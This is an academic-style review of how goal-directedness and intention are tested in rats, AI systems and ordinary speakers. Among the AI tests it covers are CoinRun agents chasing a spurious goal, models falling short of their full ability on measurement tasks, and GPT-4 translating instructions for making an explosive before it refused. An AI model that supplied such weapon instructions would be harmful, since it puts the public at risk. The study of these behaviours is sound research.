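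These findings also affect how we should interpret failures of the desire test. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value. This could be because their habits are unusually strong or because their goal-directed control is weak. De Wit and colleagues think their findings support the weak-control explanation, since these tests do not seem to detect the effects of extra practice in healthy people.

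If an action is intentional only when it passes the desire test, an overtrained rat does not press the lever intentionally. This may be right for the rat, but the test gives a strange result for people. Someone who sets off for work on a Saturday out of habit is still driving on purpose, although he has no reason to go there. The test shows that his destination does not depend on what he now wants, but not that he has stopped acting.

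A rat that presses out of habit will presumably also press less after receiving the unpleasant pellets a few times. It may therefore still meet the causal criterion by learning from the consequences, as DQN does. A goal-directed rat can adjust before experiencing those consequences, more like R-Max.

### Whether the rat believes anything

A rat presses less for a pellet it has come to dislike. One explanation is that the rat believes pressing produces pellets. A simpler explanation, which might be enough, is that the thought of pressing brings pellets to mind, and the thought of pellets now puts the rat off. Thinking of salt may likewise make someone think of pepper, though she doesn't believe that salt produces pepper. Such a link between thoughts can be strong or weak, but it can't be true or false as a belief can.

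de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that accounts based on such links can capture the way beliefs and desires guide human decisions. In one kind of account, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that has achieved it before. In another, the animal starts by considering a possible action, which brings its outcome to mind. If accounts of this kind work, passing both tests is compatible with there being nothing in the rat's head that says, in effect, "pressing causes pellets". Devaluation and contingency degradation show that the rat's pressing depends on its results and their value. They do not show whether the states responsible have the content of a sentence.

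The rat may be more than a set of responses. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that at least two kinds of purposive action exist, because no single model fits every case. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, holds that an animal can have reasons for acting in particular situations without having general concepts. It must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must fit together to some extent, but it need not be able to use what it knows for every purpose. A rat might then have a reason to press this lever for these pellets, even if it could not use the information that the lever produces them in any other way.

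## Tests of goal-directedness and intention in AI systems

An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever to get food by making the food worthless to the rat, or by stopping the lever from delivering it, and seeing whether the rat still presses. Researchers have tried similar tests on AI systems. They can restart a program from the same point as often as they like. They can often change a language model's situation by adding a sentence to its prompt, but the sentence may change more than they intended.

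### Coins, bananas and ambulances

Ward and colleagues define intention by behaviour. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They first applied this definition to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, one program had always found the coin at the far right of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. Another program, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. Nobody could have told from the training levels what the first program was pursuing, because the coin and the end of the level were always in the same place.

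Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In another test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

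In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and claiming to know how to make it already. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised this, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user. But if the sentence changed GPT-4's goals, its refusal is weak evidence of what it intended before.

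The sentence did two things at once, as the doctors did when they told their patients which of them had received the pill. A better test would include a control in which the user names the explosive but doesn't mention knowing how to make it. The apple is the equivalent control in the banana test.

The ambulance was also only described to the model. A description can be enough to change an agent's plans, as it is when people hear that the lift is broken. But we then have to assume that the model believed the description and drew no other conclusions from it.

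### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much a goal helps us predict what a system does. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. We can then calculate the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese.

1. We describe a mouse at every possible level of success, assuming nothing about its behaviour beyond how often it succeeds.
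2. We pick the description that best predicts the real mouse, which here is "goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time".
3. We average the logarithm of the probability that this description gives to each thing the mouse does: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. We subtract the result for a pure guess, ln 0.5 = −0.69, which leaves 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. If we don't know the system's goal, we can test many possible goals and keep the highest score. The score is always 0 for a goal that the system cannot affect.

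MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on programs crossing a small simulated grid beside a cliff. Programs that moved at random more often scored lower. Even programs that performed perfectly scored lower for their assigned goal when it was easier to reach, because success is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal when many routes lead to it.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only 60 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.02, although it wants the cheese as much as any other mouse. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score is only a lack of evidence for a goal. A high score can also mislead. The first CoinRun program would presumably have scored well for collecting coins on its training levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish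 such spurious goals from real ones.

### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with ability by measuring it separately. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model uses towards the goal it has been given:

(actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result if it used its full ability − result of acting at random)

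In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses its full ability.

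They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

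Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they did the whole task, so the longer conversation does not seem to be the main reason they fell short on the whole task. The models may also have had other goals. For example, the researchers point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score therefore means that a model did not fully pursue the goal in the prompt, though it might have been pursuing another goal very effectively.

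The consequences of the models' actions also stayed the same throughout, so the study does not test whether the models would adapt if those consequences changed.

### When the tools stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, changed what actions achieve without telling the models. Each model handled 90 scheduling requests using three groups of simulated tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group was reliable at a time, and a model could find out which only by using the tools. Group A was reliable for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each run in three ways: B stayed reliable, A became reliable again, or C became reliable for the first time. A model could complete a request only if it called at least one tool from the reliable group. The table shows how often each model completed the next 25 requests,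 averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | B stays reliable | A is reliable again | C is reliable for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

These figures make some models look more adaptable than they were. MiMo sent 82 percent of its calls to A when A was reliable again, but only 40 percent to B when B had been reliable all along. It seems to have kept calling A throughout, so it was already doing so when A started working again. When C became reliable, GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls there, and it tried all three groups on about half of the requests. A model that tries every group can complete a request without learning which group is reliable. But calling unreliable tools did not stop a request from counting as complete, so GPT-5.5 had little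 reason to be more selective.

Ye then instructed the models to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to change groups after a failure. Ye's main score is high only if a model sends most of its calls to the right group after every change. With the instruction, it rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but it hardly changed for the other two. GPT-5.5 had therefore been able to follow the changes but hadn't done so, and its first score understated its ability. The improvement is weaker evidence that the model adapts of its own accord, since Ye supplied the rule for adapting. Stronger models have appeared since.

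### Preferences that don't motivate

Another way to study a language model's preferences is to ask it to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. Its answers tend to fit a consistent ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked higher. The outcomes included saving the lives of people of different nationalities and adopting various policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices.

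The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries, one written for an outcome the writer had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low, without access to the sponsor's promise. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, about what we would expect by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

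The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for a good performance, the models' entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons with entries written without it, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. What the sponsor promised also affected the entries, since those written for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor.

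This resembles the desire test for rats, with a promise in place of a food pellet. The models failed it, so we shouldn't assume that a model's stated preferences will guide its behavior elsewhere. But the failure does not show that they have no preferences. They may not have believed the sponsor was real. A conscientious translator might also prefer that her fee go to one charity over another, and still translate equally well for both.

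### Looking for agency in the mechanism

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems into three classes by how they process information rather than how well they perform, and simulates an example of each. A Class I system, such as a simple thermostat, responds to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but follows a fixed rule. The example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule, as in a memristor that gradually adjusts its sensitivity. The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

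The adaptive memristor would adjust its sensitivity in the same way even if its output had no effect on anything, so a Class III system can fail the causal criterion. The second class is also hard to tell from the third, because we can describe the memristor either as changing its rule or as following a fixed rule for updating and using a stored setting. The frozen language model raised the same difficulty. The paper rejects Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, on the grounds that agency would then belong to the perspective and not to the system, but its own classes seem to depend on a frame of reference too.

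Drawing on Davidson, Wilson and colleagues, including Albarracin (2026), hold in *Active Inference* that an agent's actions must be based on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be causally explained by them. They argue that simulated agents built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience, meet all three conditions. Such an agent has one set of probabilities for the state of the world, which serve as its beliefs, and another for what it would like to observe, which serve as its desires. It chooses actions that it expects to bring about what it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty.

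Wilson and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, go right or consult a cue. Cheese is on one side and an electric shock on the other, and the cue shows which is which. Once the agent goes left or right, it is stuck there. They measure its agency by its *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. When each action leads to different observations, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. At first, going left and going right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent effectively has two options, picking a side or consulting the cue, and its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. After it consults the cue, all three actions have different results, and its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once it is stuck, its actions make no difference to what it observes,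 and its empowerment is 0.

Empowerment seems to measure how much control an agent has, not whether it is an agent. A prisoner in a bare cell can affect very little, but she still has the capacity to act. Likewise, an agent that gets stuck keeps its desires and its way of choosing.

This agent's designers also wrote in its beliefs and desires, so we can identify them. Nobody has done this for a language model, and Wilson and colleagues did not test one. To apply Davidson's conditions to a language model, we would first have to find its beliefs and desires.

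### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a test of behaviour with a search for such beliefs. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid presented as text. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. The key still seemed to influence the model's path, since 75 percent of its wasted moves went towards the key.

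This is a positive result for the causal criterion. The researchers changed what picking up the key would achieve, the grid accurately reflected the change, and the model mostly stopped picking up the key. The result depends on counting a frozen model's response to a new grid as a change of policy.

The intentional stance, which does not require us to look inside the model, also succeeds here. If we suppose that the model wants to reach the goal, we can correctly predict at least 97 percent of its moves in these grids, and we can explain some of the rest by supposing that it is also attracted to keys. The stance does less well in the hardest mazes of another test, where only 67 percent of the model's moves were optimal.

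On the standard theory, the model acts intentionally only if states with the right content cause its moves, so the key test is only indirect evidence. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal states, and it identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on this map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from lack of a goal, or in Davidson's terms, from a false belief and not a missing desire.

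The evidence for this explanation is weak. The model has only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good, so many of its mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map just by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map.

More importantly, we don't know that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal states with states from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed its choice of moves only when they replaced the states in every layer of the network at once, and only at the places where it had read the grid or was about to move. Replacing the states in a single layer at the places from which they had reconstructed the map had no effect.

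## Surveys of what people call intentional

People who look for a language model's beliefs and desires assume that acting intentionally requires them. Philosophers have defended that assumption largely by saying what "we" would call intentional in particular cases. But Anscombe and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give different verdicts even on the man pumping poisoned water. Researchers have since asked people with no theory to defend about similar cases.

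### The chairman and the environment

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe 2003) describes a survey of 78 people in a Manhattan park. One group read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", adds that he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of the second group said he helped it intentionally.

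Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 percent said he did so intentionally.

Knobe and Bertram Malle concluded in 1997 that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe later thought this conclusion too hasty. Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew the claim after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper.

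The chairman result has held up much better than many findings in psychology. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published effects with large samples. For this one, 7,982 people rated how far they agreed that the chairman acted intentionally. The averages were 5.34 out of 7 for harm and 2.17 for help, a somewhat larger gap than Knobe's. The project also retested a related study in which 44 people had judged a film director's encouragement of kissing more intentional when the couples were gay men. The original researchers took this as a sign of hidden disapproval, but *Many Labs 2* found no such difference among 7,117 people.

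One recent study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 416 Iranian students eight new stories about harm and eight about help, and found the asymmetry in none of them. Each story had only 26 readers, but a gap as wide as 82 to 23 percent should show up even in groups of that size. Because the stories were new, the result gives little reason to doubt the original one. The asymmetry may depend on the story, or on who is reading it.

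### What the asymmetry rules out

The chairman would have started the programme for the profit even if the same harm or benefit to the environment had been going to happen anyway. Formal definitions of intention based on what the agent would have done therefore imply that he intends neither effect, but most people say that he harms the environment intentionally and does not help it intentionally. If we instead count every effect that someone is certain will follow, as with oblique intent in English law, he intends both effects, which matches the majority judgment only for the harm. The chairman has the same aim and the same foresight in both cases, so any definition that mentions only aims and foresight must treat the cases alike and contradict one of the two majorities.

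One reply is that acting intentionally differs from intending. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) contrast the Simple View, on which doing something intentionally requires intending to do it, with a less demanding alternative. If we reject the Simple View, as Michael Bratman did, we can say that the chairman harms the environment intentionally without intending to. Ward and colleagues could accept this, since they set out to define only the intention with which someone acts.

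But this does not explain the help story, and the asymmetry extends beyond the word "intentionally". According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people are also more willing to say of the harmful chairman than of the helpful one that he intended the outcome, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it. They are also more willing to say that he *knew* about it, although the vice-president tells both chairmen equally plainly.

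### Whether people are only expressing blame

Across Knobe's two experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. So perhaps people don't think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and say he did only because denying it would sound like excusing him.

If people call the chairman's harm to the environment intentional as a way of condemning him, they should stop once they can condemn him in another way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tested this in 2021 by asking people whether they agreed with a single statement, that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did harm it knowingly and deserves blame. They agreed about as much as others agreed that a chairman who helped the environment had not done so intentionally.

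Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, point out that people may have accepted the whole statement only because they wanted to blame the chairman. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with "to blame" or "not to blame", so people could blame the chairman whether or not they thought he acted intentionally. Even so, 52 percent put "intentionally, and to blame" first, and 21 percent put "not intentionally, but to blame" first. In a second study, with 250 people, agreement with each statement was about the same whether people saw it alone or next to the other three.

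This is good evidence that people are not choosing their words to avoid excusing him. Blame could still distort what they sincerely think, but researchers disagree about whether it does so through emotion. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and neural evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call bad effects intentional, while ideas about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that good effects are intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* concludes that morality's influence on these judgements does not work through emotion.

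On a third view, which Knobe later suggested, people call an effect intentional when the agent's attitude towards it is favourable enough, and morality affects how favourable it must be. We expect people to oppose harming the environment, so if a man doesn't mind harming it, his attitude is favourable enough for us to say he harmed it intentionally. If he is just as indifferent to helping it, his attitude is not favourable enough for us to say he helped it intentionally.

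### Dependence on how much the agent cares

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, also start from attitudes but explain the asymmetry by causation. They propose that people think someone did a thing intentionally to the extent that the person's attitude towards it caused it. An attitude is the positive, negative or zero value the person puts on an outcome. It has to cause the outcome in the normal way, by affecting how worthwhile an action seems and so what the person decides to do.

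They draw on research about how people judge causes. When lightning starts a forest fire, the fire needed both lightning and oxygen, but we say the lightning caused it. On the theory they adopt, we imagine various ways things might have gone, mostly normal ones, and pick out as the cause whatever the outcome varies with. We readily imagine the forest without lightning but hardly ever without oxygen, so we pick the lightning.

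Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing to him, so he starts the programme in both stories. People think he ought to care about the environment, so they imagine a chairman who does. Suppose that harming the environment is worth −15 to this better chairman and helping it is worth 15.

- In the harm story, the programme is now worth 10 − 15 = −5. He turns it down, and the environment comes to no harm.
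- In the help story, the programme is now worth 10 + 15 = 25. He starts it, just as the indifferent chairman did.

So only the harm depends on how much the chairman cares about the environment. The help would depend on it too if we imagined a chairman who hated the environment so much that he counted helping it as a loss of 15. But this is not a normal attitude, so people seldom think of it.

This reverses Ward and colleagues' test. They suppose that an outcome will happen anyway and ask what the agent would then do. Quillien and German suppose that the agent cares more or less about the outcome and ask whether it would still happen. The two tests can give different results for the same act. Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burns down his garage, but a decent neighbour would have left the garage alone, so Quillien and German's account predicts that people will say he destroyed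 the car intentionally.

In their simplest experiment, 195 people read 19 sentences about a woman called Anne doing things such as sweating, stealing peaches and watering her plants. Half rated how intentional each thing was, and the others rated how much it depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The two sets of average ratings had a correlation of 0.96. Another 198 people read the chairman stories. They agreed much more strongly that his not caring caused the harm than that it caused the help, as the account predicts. But they always answered the question about causes first, which may have influenced their answers about intentions.

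In the most telling experiment, which does not involve blame, a two-man committee votes on a professor's request for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes and she gets the computers. Some participants read that the request needed both votes. Under that rule, Mr B would usually have blocked it, so his vote seems to make the difference. Others read that one vote was enough. Mr A would then usually have got the request through alone, so his vote seems to matter more.

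The 133 people in the final sample judged intentions in the same way. When the request needed both votes, they rated Mr B as having given her the computers more intentionally than Mr A (5.67 against 5.22 out of 7). When one vote was enough, they rated Mr A higher (5.39 against 4.83). These differences are small, but a general tendency to see unusual behaviour as more intentional would have favoured Mr B both times. People also thought Mr B's surprising vote revealed more about what he wanted, but they thought so under both rules, so this doesn't explain the reversal either.

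### Lucky shots and deviant chains

Quillien and German also surveyed people about a version of Roderick Chisholm's story of the nephew. Alice is driving to a shop to buy a gun so that she can kill Bob, and someone steps into the road. In one version she sees that it is Bob and accelerates. In the other she doesn't recognise him, brakes too late and kills him. Each of the 201 participants read only one version. Those who read the second tended to deny both that Alice killed Bob intentionally and that her desire to kill him caused his death. It is easy to imagine her wanting Bob dead that day but not hitting him, because he crossed the road a minute later.

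So a weak causal link may explain some deviant cases, but it cannot explain those in which the desire reliably causes the outcome by the wrong route. To test one of these, Quillien and German described an office where workers have chips in their brains. In one version, a worker asks for cooler air by thinking the request. In the other, the chip detects that he would like the room cooler, and the system turns on the air conditioning without him deciding anything. The table gives the average ratings for all three pairs of stories.

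| Story | The agent's attitude caused it | The agent did it intentionally | Top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | 7.23 | 7.26 | 9 |
| Chairman helps the environment | 4.42 | 3.06 | 9 |
| Alice recognises Bob and accelerates | 6.17 | 6.78 | 7 |
| Alice does not recognise Bob | 3.48 | 2.76 | 7 |
| Worker thinks a request to the chip | 5.22 | 5.26 | 7 |
| Chip acts on what the worker would like | 4.64 | 3.15 | 7 |

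With the automatic chip, people tended to agree that the room got cooler because the worker wanted it to, but not that he cooled it intentionally. Quillien and German expect people to answer the same way about Davidson's climber, whose desire works through his nerves instead of a decision. In the other two pairs, the ratings for acting intentionally differ more than the ratings for causation. Quillien and German do not know why, so something besides causation may be affecting the answers.

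Whether an act is immoral also affects whether people call it intentional. In another of Knobe's surveys, a poor marksman's hand slips and his wild shot happens to hit the bull's-eye. Only 28 percent said that he hit it intentionally, compared with 79 percent for an expert's clean shot. But when an equally lucky shot killed the aunt he was trying to murder, most people said that he killed her intentionally. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, likewise report that people call immoral acts more intentional than morally neutral ones when the plan goes wrong but the agent still gets the result he wanted. But in 2003 David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom found that people give less blame, and less praise, when someone's intention leads to the intended result in an unusual way. Many of the philosophers' own examples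 of deviance are killings, so the immorality of the act may influence their verdicts as well as the causal chain.

Quillien and German admit that they cannot properly explain the case of the aunt. The murderous desire should seem a stronger cause because it is abnormal, but a weaker one because of the luck involved. Current theories of causal judgement don't predict which effect should be stronger.

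In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien later applied the account to a case in which Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight, the only one containing poison, opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally, although each happens only if the other does. Quillien's explanation is that Joan would not have pulled the lever if she had not wanted Bill dead, but if she had wanted to open box three instead of box eight, she would still have pulled it, and box eight might still have opened.

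The account is ingenious but worryingly flexible. Earl, a good bowler, thinks he has almost no chance of knocking down some pins because his friends have told him they weigh 200 pounds. The pins are actually ordinary, and when he knocks them all down, people say he did it intentionally. A game-show contestant presses a button that she thinks will open one of ten doors at random. Someone has rigged it to always open door three, which has the car behind it, and people deny that she opened door three intentionally. Both were bound to do much better than they expected. Quillien suggests that people imagine the game without the rigged button because rigging is abnormal, whereas wooden pins are normal. That may be true, but it is a guess made after seeing the answers. The account would be easier to test if researchers first measured which alternatives people imagine and then used them to predict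 people's verdicts.

### What usage can settle

A survey can refute a claim about the ordinary concept. For example, Knobe's survey of 78 people is a good reply to the claim that we never call side effects intentional, and Mele accepted this reply. But a majority answer may still be wrong, as it would be if most people called a whale a fish. Knobe agrees that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal".

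Intentional action may differ from whales more than this comparison suggests. A biologist can dissect a whale, but it is not obvious what we could examine to discover that the chairman did not really harm the environment intentionally. If we use the word "intentional" to sort conduct for praise and blame, then how people use it is a large part of what there is to know. If the word is meant to name a kind of causal process in the mind, then people could be wrong about it, and the moral asymmetry is a likely place for them to go wrong. The surveys are compatible with both views.

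The surveys also reveal little about agency. On the standard conception, someone acts if he does something intentionally, and each chairman intentionally starts a programme. Both are therefore agents, whether or not they brought about the side effects intentionally. A person who denies that the second chairman helped the environment intentionally can still agree that he helped it. Quillien and German's definition applies only to someone who already has attitudes and makes decisions, so we cannot use it to determine which systems do.
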